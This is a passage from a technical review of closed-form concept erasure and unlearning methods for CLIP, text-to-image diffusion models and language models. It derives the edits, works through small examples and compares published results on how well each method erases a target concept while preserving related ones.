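| SLUG | Pictures to forget and retain | One celebrity | 73.1% → 0.0% | 60.1% → 60.0% (ImageNet) |
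| CLIPErase | Pictures to forget and retain | One class of CIFAR-100 | 86.1% → 0.0% | 72.9% → 91.0% |

Only the first two rows share a task, and both come from one team testing its own method against a competitor's. The competing method was designed and tested for removing a few classes, so its collapse at 40% may partly reflect settings that suit smaller requests. The CCUP paper also reports inconsistent starting accuracies for ViT-B/32 on Stanford Cars, about 82% before the 40% edit and about 68% before the three-class edit. Leaving out three car models cannot explain the 14-point gap, so the two experiments probably differed in data or scoring.

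The retained accuracies also measure different things. Methods that train on retained pictures look best on the data set that supplied those pictures. Kravets and Namboodiri adapted an older method of this kind to forget one car model at a time. Accuracy on the other cars rose from 55.8% to 71.1%, but accuracy on flowers, which were not used in the training, fell from 66.1% to 62.2%. Accuracy on unrelated data sets is therefore a fairer measure of how an edit affected CLIP's general knowledge.

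Lin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a common test, comparing several methods on the same classes with two CLIP models, whose image encoders are the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The synthetic-image method's results varied widely. On ResNet-101, it lowered accuracy on the forgotten class "airplane" from 70.6% to 3.6%. On ResNet-50, the network used in the original paper's main experiments, it raised accuracy on that class from 54.1% to 67.8%.

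They also tested the three-stage method from *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang et al., 2025). This method trains CLIP to forget, retrains it on retained samples, and then averages weights to restore its general abilities. It reduced accuracy on "box turtle" to zero on both networks. On ResNet-50, however, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.1% on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs that the method had not trained on.

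Lin and colleagues' method, ICED, trains the image encoder for five passes to suppress one concept within each picture while preserving the others. On ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy on box turtles from 68.0% to 1.2% and on STL-10 only from 93.8% to 91.4%. Their comparison omits CCUP and its companion, so it does not show how a closed-form edit would perform on the same classes and networks.

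## Protecting the concepts that remain

The edits to CLIP did the most harm to classes that resembled the forgotten ones, and the same applies to any rank-one edit. If an edit adds the matrix udᵀ to a layer's weights, the layer's output for an embedding p changes by (d · p) times the vector u. The harm to a retained concept, which researchers call collateral damage, is therefore proportional to the overlap between the concept's embedding and d, the direction the edit acts on.

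Much of the work on reducing it concerns text-to-image generators, where a closed-form edit usually changes the matrices that read the prompt.

### Where a generator reads the prompt

Stable Diffusion, the generator used in most of this research, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns the prompt into one embedding per token (a word or part of a word). The denoising network takes in these embeddings through its cross-attention layers.

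Each of these layers has two matrices, W_K and W_V, which map a token's embedding e to a key, W_K e, and a value, W_V e. For each position in the image, the layer compares a query vector with every key, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and uses these weights to average the values. A token's key therefore determines where in the image it has influence, and its value determines what it contributes there.

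### The least-squares edit

Later closed-form methods build on Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023). UCE redirects an unwanted concept to a harmless one. For example, it can redirect "church" to "temple", so the generator draws a temple when someone asks for a church.

Let W₀ be the original key or value matrix, c the embedding of the unwanted concept, c* that of its replacement, and p₁, p₂ and so on the embeddings of the concepts to protect. UCE finds the matrix W that minimises

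‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wpⱼ − W₀pⱼ‖² + α‖W − W₀‖².

The first term redirects the target. The other two, as in CCUP, protect the retained concepts and limit the overall change. Setting the derivative to zero, again as for CCUP, gives

W = (W₀c*cᵀ + Σⱼ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ + αW₀) N⁻¹, where N = ccᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ + αI.

UCE erases several concepts at once by adding a copy of the first term for each one. If no concepts are protected, the formula reduces to that of TIME, an older method that protects every direction equally.

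### The overlap theorem

Subtracting W₀ from the solution leaves the edit itself:

W − W₀ = W₀(c* − c) cᵀN⁻¹.

This is a rank-one matrix with u = W₀(c* − c) and d = N⁻¹c. The outputs for the target and for a protected concept p both move along u, and the ratio of the two movements is

|cᵀN⁻¹p| / cᵀN⁻¹c.

A theorem in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much erasing a target concept c disturbs a protected concept p. If the overlap cᵀN⁻¹p is at least λ times cᵀN⁻¹c, for some positive λ, the edit disturbs p by at least λ times as much as it disturbs c. With λ = 0.5, moving the target "church" by 10 units moves the protected concept by at least 5. The overlap is an ordinary dot product except for the factor N⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions that the listed concepts already occupy.

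If c = (1, 0) and the only protected concept is p = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.6α/(0.64 + α). The ratio is 0.37 at α = 1 and 0.08 at α = 0.1. It approaches zero as α shrinks, and approaches the cosine, 0.6, as α grows.

In this example, all the damage to p comes from the α term. A regression line, to which Zhang and colleagues compare UCE, misses data points only when there are too many to fit. Similarly, for a single target, some matrix satisfies the first two terms of the UCE objective exactly unless the target's embedding is a weighted sum of the protected ones. The theorem therefore matters when α is sizeable or when the target's embedding is such a sum.

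### Double Projections

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Double Projections, makes protection a strict condition. The user names some safe concepts, and the first projection sets the replacement c* to the weighted sum of their embeddings that is closest to c. If the user names only one, the method uses that concept's embedding as c*, as UCE does.

The second projection restricts the edit to matrices that send every protected embedding to zero. Let c⊥ be the part of c at right angles to all the protected embeddings. The smallest edit that redirects the target completely is

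W − W₀ = W₀(c* − c) c⊥ᵀ / ‖c⊥‖².

In the example, c⊥ = (0.64, −0.48). Its dot product with p is zero, so the output for p does not change. The UCE formula approaches this edit as α shrinks to zero, so Double Projections is the limiting case of UCE when there is one target.

Strict protection makes the edit larger. The edit's size is proportional to 1/‖c⊥‖, which grows quickly as the target and a protected concept become more alike, as does the distortion from SPLICE. A large edit can badly disturb a concept that the user forgot to list. If c is a weighted sum of the protected embeddings, c⊥ is zero and no such edit exists. Because each protected concept can use up a dimension, Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that protects only the leading singular directions of a long list.

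The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time. An image classifier then checked generated pictures for the erased object and the other nine. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) and AGE erase concepts by training the generator, while ConceptPrune deletes neurons.

| Method | Accuracy on the erased object (85.9% before) | Loss on the other nine, in points | Time |
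|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 | 11.2 minutes |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7% | 32.5 | 6.2 minutes |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 | 91.4 minutes |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 | 7.2 seconds |
| Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 | 7.4 seconds |

Most of UCE's failure to erase comes from two objects, the golf ball and the cassette player. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to UCE's released code, which edits only the last token of a phrase. Redirecting "ball" to "sphere" leaves "golf" intact, so the generator still draws golf balls. On the other eight objects, the two methods erase about equally well, with an average accuracy on the erased object of 1.3% for UCE and 0.8% for Double Projections. UCE still causes more collateral damage, 5.0 points compared with 1.9.

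The results for artists' styles were similar, with smaller differences between the methods. Averaged over five artists, the score for the erased style fell from 79.5% to 11.7% with Double Projections, 14.5% with UCE and 21.0% with ESD. Scores for the other styles fell by 0.5, 1.1 and 8.8 points respectively.

Double Projections leaves the protected embeddings exactly unchanged, but it can still degrade the protected concepts because the text encoder adds information about each token's position and mixes in information from neighbouring tokens. The embedding of "church" in "An image of Church" therefore differs from the one on the protected list. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in FLUX, a newer generator, by editing the layer that first turns tokens into embeddings, before any mixing. Accuracy on the erased objects fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, and accuracy on the other objects fell by 0.6 points.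 UCE reduced accuracy on the erased objects only to 23.9% and lowered it on the others by 2.2 points.

The first projection also helped in FLUX. After the edit, the classifier still detected a church in 12% of pictures when "factory" was the only safe concept, but in only 3% when "tower" and "factory" were both safe concepts.

### CARE and the corrected target direction

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) presents CARE, which edits the value vectors while the generator runs and leaves the weights unchanged. CARE builds on AdaVD, which records the value vector t of the unwanted concept and subtracts from each value vector v its component along t. A gate strengthens the subtraction when v and t point in nearly the same direction and almost turns it off otherwise.

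The vector t also contains whatever the target shares with other concepts. CARE therefore records the values of a few retained concepts, called anchors, as b₁ to b_M and replaces t with

d = ((1/M) Σ bₘbₘᵀ + γI)⁻¹ t.

The inverse shrinks the components of t along directions where the anchors are large. The user sets γ, and when γ is very large the method reduces to AdaVD.

Suppose the first coordinate of a value represents the look all cartoon characters share, and the second represents what is particular to Snoopy. Snoopy's value is (1, 1), and every anchor's is (1, 0). With the gate fully open, AdaVD moves Snoopy to (0, 0) and another character from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). With γ = 0.5, CARE's d is proportional to (1, 3), which moves Snoopy to (0.6, −0.2) and the other character to (0.9, −0.3). The other character therefore changes less than half as much as under AdaVD. As γ approaches zero,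 Snoopy's value approaches (1, 0), a generic cartoon, and the change to the other character approaches zero.

The same kind of correction turns δ into w in the two-class LEACE formula. But CARE, like INLP, uses the corrected direction both to measure the concept and to subtract it.

Upman and colleagues compared CARE with three trained erasers, Concept Ablation, MACE and SPM, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure score is the CLIP similarity between the images and the target's name, so lower is better. They measured preservation with FID, a distance between the statistics of two sets of images, so a lower FID means less change. The table averages FID over the retained concepts in each test.

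| Method | Snoopy: erasure (28.5 before) | Snoopy: FID | Van Gogh: erasure (29.2 before) | Van Gogh: FID | Bruce Lee: erasure (30.8 before) | Bruce Lee: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 25.4 | 33.0 | 28.8 | 88.5 | 31.4 | 48.3 |
| MACE | 20.8 | 84.2 | 27.7 | 73.6 | 25.0 | 72.5 |
| SPM | 23.9 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 53.6 | 27.8 | 18.2 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 24.9 | 6.2 | 20.7 | 7.8 |
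| CARE | 19.4 | 4.8 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 18.4 | 4.7 |

AdaVD already had most of the advantage over the trained erasers, and the corrected direction adds a smaller improvement. The FID scores probably also exaggerate the advantage. If they compare edited with unedited pictures, as seems likely, a gated edit scores well because it leaves many retained pictures almost unchanged, while a trained eraser scores badly even when it draws a different but good Picasso. Upman and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the AdaVD paper rather than rerunning those methods.

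CARE was also less successful at erasing several targets at once. When it erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's score fell only to 22.6, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.9.

Upman and colleagues describe γ as controlling the balance between erasing and preserving. For Bruce Lee, the change was abrupt. The erasure score was 30.0 at γ = 0.10, close to the unedited model's, and 17.2 at γ = 0.20. Using anchors closely related to Bruce Lee instead of the default set worsened both the erasure score (from 17.2 to 22.9) and the FID for Tom Cruise (from 6.5 to 10.0). Anchors too similar to the target make CARE protect features it should remove.

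### CASE and directions from activations

UCE and Double Projections describe a concept by the embedding of its name, which stays the same throughout generation. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, instead record what the cross-attention layers output while the generator is drawing the concept. They call the method CASE (another version of the paper uses the name PURE). It works as follows:

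1. Write six short prompts for the target, such as "painting by Van Gogh", and six for each concept to retain.
2. Run ten denoising steps for each prompt from each of ten random starting points. At every step, record each cross-attention layer's output, averaged over the image.
3. For each layer, use the singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for 95% of the target's recorded outputs. Let P_F be the projection onto them, and let P_R be the same for the retained concepts.
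4. Multiply the layer's key and value matrices by E = I − P_F(I − P_R).

Among all matrices that leave the retained directions unchanged, E is the closest to I − P_F, which deletes the target's directions. If the target lies along (1, 0) and the retained concept along (0.6, 0.8), E has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0, 1). It keeps (0.6, 0.8) intact and shrinks (1, 0) to (0.36, 0), where 0.36 is the square of the cosine between the two directions. When the concepts overlap, CASE leaves part of the target in place, whereas Double Projections redirects all of it but makes a larger edit.

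The recorded outputs are averages of value vectors, so their directions suit the value matrix. It is less clear why they should also suit the key matrix.

Moon and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction by training linear classifiers to recognise a concept from the six prompts, then testing them on more varied ones. A classifier restricted to the text directions recognised 12% of the new prompts, and one restricted to the activation directions recognised 64%, even when both used only six vectors. Replacing activation directions with text directions in CASE raised the share of pictures that still showed the target from 13.9% to 39.2%, with little change in retention.

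The main test used the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark and Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each target concept, it measured how often detectors detected the target in pictures generated from 10,000 prompts, and how often they detected nine other concepts of the same category in pictures that should show them. The table gives both rates as percentages. ESD, Receler and MACE are erasure methods that use training.

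| Method | Styles: target | Styles: others | Characters: target | Characters: others | Celebrities: target | Celebrities: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5 | 63.6 | 85.5 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 62.1 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 40.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 7.8 | 46.7 |
| Receler | 3.3 | 28.7 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 2.0 | 39.9 |
| MACE | 18.9 | 45.4 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 0.1 | 34.1 |
| AdaVD | 34.7 | 63.7 | 3.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
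| UCE | 37.2 | 14.0 | 1.1 | 48.2 | 0.2 | 47.4 |
| CASE | 20.7 | 60.1 | 7.7 | 59.8 | 10.2 | 60.7 |

The trained erasers removed the targets more completely but damaged similar concepts much more. CASE lost at most 6.5 points on those concepts. It also had the best combined score in every category, which includes image quality and resistance to adversarial prompts. On characters, AdaVD did better by both measures in the table, and CASE's higher combined score comes largely from its resistance to adversarial prompts.

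The prompts for the nine other concepts supplied the retained directions, so these figures describe concepts that CASE was set up to protect. Moon and colleagues found that retention dropped sharply without any retained prompts. In the nudity test, where they used none, detections fell from 37.7% to 1.6%, but retention of related concepts also fell, from 60.9% to 40.2%.

### Erasing many concepts at once

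Each additional target adds directions to remove, so the overlap with everything else grows. Moon and colleagues erased up to 100 artists' styles together, without using retained prompts. The CLIP similarity between pictures and prompts was 16.2 for the erased style and 25.1 for retained styles when one style was erased, and 16.3 and 19.6 when 100 were erased. MACE, designed for long lists of targets, scored 13.8 and 15.4, so it erased more but damaged the retained styles nearly as much as the erased ones.

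Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, designed a closed-form edit for long lists, called ScaPre. When a request covers dozens of concepts, their edits can pull the same weights in different directions. ScaPre finds the new matrix W by solving

BW + WA = V*Cᵀ.

The columns of C are the target embeddings, and the columns of V* are the outputs that should replace the original ones. A penalises weights along the directions the targets occupy. B penalises each output coordinate according to how well it reveals whether the input contains a target. A final step moves W back towards the original weights.

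Deng and colleagues report that ScaPre erases 50 concepts in 120 seconds and can erase up to five times as many as the best competing method while keeping image quality acceptable. In their derivation, they write that V* is often zero, which is puzzling because the equation's only solution is then W = 0, and the final step would have to rebuild everything the generator should keep.

### The entanglement theorem

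All these methods look for directions that belong to the target alone. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that for many concepts no edit can avoid harming similar ones. Their argument has five parts:

1. Concepts occupy regions. Choose one cross-attention layer and one denoising step, and record the activation for every prompt whose picture contains a given concept. These activations form the concept's region. Enlarge every region by a small margin. The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the target's enlarged region, by volume, that other concepts' enlarged regions also cover.
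2. Erasure must be robust. For every prompt, including prompts that only hint at the target, the probability that the picture contains it must be at most ε.
3. Generation is smooth. If an activation moves by some distance, the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most L times that distance.
4. Erasure must move the target's whole region. If the original model was certain to draw the target, the probability has to fall from 1 to ε, so by the smoothness assumption each activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
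5. Other concepts share this movement. At least a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the part of the region that must move.

The average movement over the prompts for other concepts is therefore at least

κ(1 − ε)/L.

If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) changes at least some other activations. Wang and colleagues estimated κ in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

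The fifth part does not follow from the definition of κ, which measures the share of the target's region that other concepts cover, not the share of their prompts that fall in the overlap. Suppose only one of 100 other concepts overlaps the target, and it covers 80% of the target's region. Then κ is 0.8, but at most 1% of the other concepts' prompts can fall in the overlap. The full proof adds a regularity assumption, which would have to exclude cases like this.

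The paper's measurements suggest the same gap. For horses, with ε = 0.05 and the measured L of 0.174, the formula requires an average movement of at least 4.4. STEREO, an eraser trained to resist adversarial prompts, moved similar concepts by about 9.0 and unrelated ones by 2.1. If most other concepts are unrelated to horses, the average over all of them could fall below 4.4. The result is therefore more convincing as a claim about a target's close neighbours than about all other concepts.

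Some of those neighbours are also part of the concept being erased. The neighbours of dogs are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, and those of horses include ponies, mares and foals. An eraser that removes dogs completely has to remove labradors, regardless of the geometry. Donkeys and zebras, which are also neighbours of horses, are a fairer test of whether erasure spares other concepts.

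### Can better directions escape the trade-off?

The theorem applies to any edit, however it works, so if its premises hold, choosing a better direction cannot reduce the damage below the minimum. It is still unclear how far above that minimum existing methods are. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table shows five of the methods. RECE extends UCE by searching for embeddings that still produce the target and removing those too. CPE and TRUST are trained erasers designed to protect other concepts.

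| Method | Type | Pictures in which the named target was gone | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed form | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| RECE | Closed form | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| TRUST | Trained | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| CPE | Trained | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| STEREO | Trained | 99.8% | 18.0% |

None of the 13 methods both erased the target in over 90% of pictures and preserved over 80% of its neighbouring concepts. But STEREO and CPE erased named targets almost equally well, and CPE preserved four times as many neighbouring concepts. The design of an edit therefore greatly affects how many neighbouring concepts survive, even if it cannot remove the trade-off.

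Damage also rose with the overlap. STEREO preserved 32.0% of neighbours when it erased castles, but 1.8% when it erased dogs. The trend was much weaker in a second set of five targets, from snakes to cars, where average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

The overlap depends on where it is measured. The estimate for castles is 0.27 halfway through denoising, 0.77 at an earlier step, and 0.72 in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. One of the text encoders in FLUX showed no measurable overlap for any of the five main targets. An edit made where concepts are well separated might therefore do less harm, which would fit the good results of Double Projections on FLUX. However, that test named the object in its prompts, and none of its ten objects were closely related. Wang and colleagues tested only two closed-form edits, UCE and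 RECE, so it is still unknown whether Double Projections, CARE or CASE could remove horses and leave donkeys intact.

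## How many directions a layer can lose

An edit that removes too few directions fails to remove the concept, while one that removes too many also removes information that other behaviour depends on. The minimum number of directions depends on the concept and on what counts as removal. For linear guardedness, a short calculation gives the exact minimum. The maximum depends on everything else the layer does, so researchers mostly have to measure it.

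### Why k classes need at most k − 1 directions

To guard a concept, an edit has to send every column of the cross-covariance matrix C to zero. Column i is pᵢ(μᵢ − μ), the deviation of class i's mean from the overall mean, weighted by the class's share of the data. A concept with k classes has k columns, but they add up to zero:

Σᵢ pᵢ(μᵢ − μ) = Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ − μ = 0.

This holds because the shares add up to 1 and the overall mean is the weighted average of the class means. The columns therefore sum to zero, so a matrix that sends k − 1 of them to zero also sends the last one to zero.

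Suppose three equally common classes have mean embeddings (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The overall mean is (1, 1, 1), and the class means deviate from it by (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). These deviations lie in one plane, so the edit removes two directions. It can keep the third, (1, 1, 1), because the classes have the same average along it.

Some concepts need fewer than k − 1 directions. If the means of "small", "medium" and "large" lie on a straight line, removing that line's direction is enough. The exact minimum is the rank of C, because an edit that removes fewer directions leaves at least two class means different.

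The bound assumes that each example belongs to exactly one class. *LEACE* also allows numerical labels, such as a person's age and income. The columns for k numerical labels need not add up to zero, so the edit may have to remove k directions. With these labels, the guarantee covers only squared error.

### Removing parts of speech from BERT

*LEACE* compares this minimum with the number of directions an iterative method removes in practice. The concept was a word's part of speech, with 18 tags such as noun and verb, and the model was BERT-base, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions. LEACE removed 17 of them, or 2.2%.

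INLP removed 360 directions, which is 46.9% of the layer's total and 21 times as many as LEACE removed. Each of its 20 rounds trains a classifier with one weight vector for each of the 18 tags, then projects out those vectors. After all 20 rounds, a new classifier could still predict the tag more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

Deleting almost half of a layer, as INLP did, also makes it hard to tell where BERT relies on part-of-speech information, because some of the damage may come from losing other information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE did the most at layer 11.

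### One direction per forgotten class

Edits that make a model forget whole classes usually remove at most one direction per class. Projecting k captions out of CLIP removes k directions, or fewer if one caption's embedding is a weighted sum of the others. The version that adds a synthetic picture of each class removes up to 2k directions.

Other methods compute the direction from class averages. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes CLIP forget a group of images by projecting out the difference between the group's mean embedding and that of the retained images. The two means have a cosine similarity of 0.929, so projecting out the group's own mean would delete 86% of the squared length of the retained mean (0.929² = 0.86). Projecting out the difference, which is also a rank-one edit, deletes only about 4% of it if the two means are equally long.

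*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) also uses one direction per class. It assumes that embeddings of the forgotten class lie almost entirely along that direction and that retained embeddings are almost at right angles to it. These assumptions can't both hold in networks like those that Lee and colleagues examined, where embeddings from any two classes had a cosine above 0.5. Because projecting the final embedding leaves the rest of the network unchanged, the method follows the projection with training.

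One direction per class may not be enough if the class forms several clusters. Suppose all retained images have the embedding (0, 0), while half of the forgotten class is at (3, 1) and half at (3, −1). Removing the first coordinate moves the clusters to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is now (0, 0), so the class is linearly guarded, but a classifier that measures the distance from zero still finds every forgotten image. Preventing this requires removing the second coordinate too.

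The k − 1 bound also applies to this stricter goal. If the forgotten class has m clusters, we can treat each cluster as a class and all the retained images as one more. Giving these m + 1 classes the same mean requires removing at most m directions.

### What a classifier's last layer can spare

Lee and colleagues tested how many directions ESC can remove before accuracy on the retained classes falls. They made a network forget ten CIFAR-100 classes and varied p, the percentage of directions that ESC removes. Each score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the retained training images and error on the forgotten ones.

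| Directions removed | Score with the existing head | Score with a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 99.01 | 98.30 |
| 5% | 98.58 | 97.30 |
| 10% | 98.30 | 95.19 |
| 50% | 95.75 | 76.66 |

In layers with 512 to 768 dimensions, 1.7% of the directions is 9 to 13, or about one per forgotten class. Removing six times as many lowered the probe-based score by only three points, so the layer could lose more than 1.7% with little damage. Removing half of the layer's directions lowered the score by almost 22 points. If the probe then classified none of the forgotten images correctly, its accuracy on the retained ones must have fallen from about 97% to 62%.

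That drop probably overstates how much information the layer lost. By the same calculation, the existing head still classified at least 92% of the retained images correctly after the layer lost half its directions. A new linear probe could in principle learn the same weights as that head, so its lower score suggests that its training stopped too early. ESC removes the largest directions first, and the probe may learn slowly from the small ones that remain.

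The number of classes partly explains why a layer can lose so many directions. A head for K classes uses at most K − 1 directions to choose between them, because a change along any other direction changes all the scores equally. For 100 classes in a layer 768 numbers wide, an edit could delete the other 669 directions without changing any prediction. ESC doesn't identify those directions, so it may remove some that the retained classes need.

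Language models have fewer directions to spare. BERT's head scores about 30,000 tokens from 768 numbers, so it could use all 768 directions. But a language model can still lose a few directions with little harm if they are the right ones. *LEACE* reports the loss of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, in bits per byte of text. Deleting a small random set of directions from every layer left the loss at 0.69. Deleting the same number of part-of-speech directions raised it to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which doesn't adjust for correlated coordinates. The number of directions an edit removes therefore poorly predicts, by itself, how much the edit harms the model.

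### Room for a null-space edit

Methods such as Double Projections, which leave the outputs for a list of preserved concepts exactly unchanged, face a limit that anyone can count in advance. Such an edit adds a matrix ΔW to the layer's weights, and every row of ΔW must be at right angles to every preserved embedding. If the layer has n inputs and r of the preserved embeddings are linearly independent, the rows can only use the remaining

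n − r

directions. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, n is 768. Preserving 100 independent concepts leaves 668 directions for the edit, and preserving 768 leaves none, so the only permitted edit is to change nothing.

Problems begin well before that, because the edit has to grow as less of the target's embedding lies in the permitted directions. With 700 independent preserved concepts, a target unrelated to any of them would have about 68/768, or 9%, of its squared length in those directions. The edit would need to be about 3.4 times as large as with no preserved concepts.

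Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, describe the resulting dilemma. A short list leaves many concepts unprotected, while a long list uses up the space for the edit. Their method, SPEED, shortens the list by removing concepts that don't need protection:

1. Compute a trial edit that erases the targets and protects nothing.
2. Measure how far the trial edit moves the output for each concept on the list.
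3. Keep only the concepts that move more than average.
4. Add slight variations of these concepts, so that the edit also protects similar prompts.
5. Compute the final edit, which leaves the outputs for the shortened list almost unchanged. It also leaves the outputs for the empty prompt and the token that starts every prompt exactly unchanged.

They tested the steps by erasing Van Gogh's style and measuring the change in four other artists' styles with FID (lower means less change). The null-space constraint alone gave an average FID of 50.4, worse than UCE's 44.5, although UCE erased less of Van Gogh's style. Fixing the empty prompt and starting token lowered FID to 48.2. Shortening the list of protected concepts lowered it to 38.0, and adding the variations lowered it to 29.4. Erasure also improved slightly, so protecting fewer concepts helped both erasure and preservation.

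The advantage over UCE grows with the number of targets. The table shows how often a detector recognised celebrities in generated pictures. Before any edit, the detector recognised 89.7% of the retained celebrities.

| Celebrities erased | Erased, UCE | Erased, SPEED | Retained, UCE | Retained, SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 71.2% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 31.9% | 88.5% |
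| 100 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 85.5% |

UCE erased the targets slightly more completely but ruined most of the other faces. SPEED took five seconds to erase 100 celebrities. The more recent *HOSE* (2026) also restricts its closed-form edit to directions at right angles to the preserved concepts.

### Protecting only the main directions

For a long list of preserved embeddings, the other remedy in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* is to protect only their k leading singular directions. This leaves n − k directions for the edit instead of n − r.

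In return, the method gives up exact preservation. The paper proves that the output for a preserved concept changes by at most

‖Z‖ σₖ₊₁,

where ‖Z‖ is the size of the edit and σₖ₊₁ is the largest singular value that the method leaves unprotected. With full protection there is no such value and the change is zero.

Suppose the preserved embeddings are (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0), and the target is (1, 0.5, 0.1). Protecting both preserved embeddings leaves only the third coordinate for the edit. The target's third coordinate is 0.1, so the edit's size is 10 times the distance the target's output has to move. If the method protects only the main direction, (1, 0, 0), the edit can also use the second coordinate, and its size falls to about twice that distance. Each preserved output then moves 19% as far as the target's, within the theorem's limit of 28%.

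The two preserved outputs move in opposite directions because the concepts differ only in the second coordinate. The directions with the largest singular values tend to represent what the preserved concepts share, while those with smaller values tend to represent how they differ. Protecting only the largest directions for a list of artists may therefore keep a general look of painting but blur the difference between Monet and Gauguin. Li and colleagues report this kind of degradation when an edit uses directions with small but nonzero singular values.

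### Hard cut-offs and soft weights

ESC and CASE either remove a direction completely or leave it alone. They can therefore remove one direction and keep another with an almost equal singular value. Soft methods instead give each direction its own weight, which sets how much of it to remove. A weight of 0.9 removes 90% of an embedding's component along that direction.

*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) edits the weights of image generators without training. According to Moon and colleagues, it computes directions from the embeddings of prompts for the target concept and scales each direction by a factor that rises with its singular value and then levels off. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) leaves out this scaling when it lists CURE among methods that apply the hard projection I − UUᵀ.

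In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Moon and colleagues found that CURE left much more of the target than their own method, CASE, which uses a hard cut-off.

| Category | Target detected, original | Target detected, CURE | Target detected, CASE | Other concepts detected, CURE | Other concepts detected, CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 65.5% | 42.7% | 20.7% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| Characters | 85.5% | 46.3% | 7.7% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
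| Celebrities | 68.5% | 48.2% | 10.2% | 58.9% | 60.7% |

CURE's milder edit did not preserve other concepts any better. Soft weights may not be the cause, though, because CURE takes its directions from text. CASE also left the target in 39.2% of pictures when it used text directions, so most of the gap between the two methods probably comes from the choice of directions.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use weights that also depend on the retained data. Let X₊ contain a layer's inputs for the forgotten concept and X₋ its inputs for everything else, and let Σ₊ = X₊X₊ᵀ and Σ₋ = X₋X₋ᵀ. They call the part of the weight matrix W that belongs to the concept its engram, a word that neuroscientists use for the physical trace of a memory:

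W⁺ = W Σ₊(Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹.

The edited layer is W − αW⁺, where α sets the strength. (If the sum has no inverse, the formula uses the pseudoinverse.)

Suppose the concept is "cat" and the inputs' components along two directions are uncorrelated. Along the first direction, the squared components sum to 9 for cat images and 1 for other images. With α = 1, the edit removes 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of each input's component along that direction. Along the second direction, the sums are 1 and 9, so the edit removes 10%. Applying the same edit again would shrink the first component from 10% of its original length to 1%, so the edit isn't a projection.

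Kwon and colleagues derive the formula under the strict condition that W⁺ has no effect on the other images. The formula doesn't satisfy this condition when cats and other images share a direction. In the example, the edit also removes 90% of the other images' component along the first direction. What the formula does minimise is

‖(W⁺ − W)X₊‖² + ‖W⁺X₋‖²,

which balances reproducing the layer's outputs for cats against affecting the outputs for everything else. With α = 1, the edited layer is the same as UCE's solution when the target's outputs should become zero, the protected list contains all the other inputs, and there is no penalty on the overall change.

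Such an edit can shrink every direction, so counting removed directions makes little sense, but adding up the weights gives a rough equivalent. In a ten-class network, the weights for all the classes add up to the number of directions that the data use. In a layer 512 numbers wide, that is an average of up to 51 directions per class, whereas linear guardedness requires removing at most one. Much of this shrinkage may be harmless, because shrinking every direction by the same proportion barely changes which class scores highest.

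The choice of α matters too. Kwon and colleagues made ResNet-18 forget one class of CIFAR-10 and compared its accuracy with a retrained model's, using a score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.930 at α = 1 and 0.984 at the best α from a grid search. But a measure of how much of the class's structure remained in the embeddings also rose, from 0.379 to 0.611. The retrained model's value was 0.410, so choosing α by the model's outputs made its embeddings less like the retrained model's.

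On Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, AI Engram with a different α for each weight matrix removed facts about fictional authors more thoroughly than UCE. Its exact memorisation score was 0.028, compared with 0.135 for UCE, but its general usefulness score was slightly lower, at 0.926 compared with 0.951.

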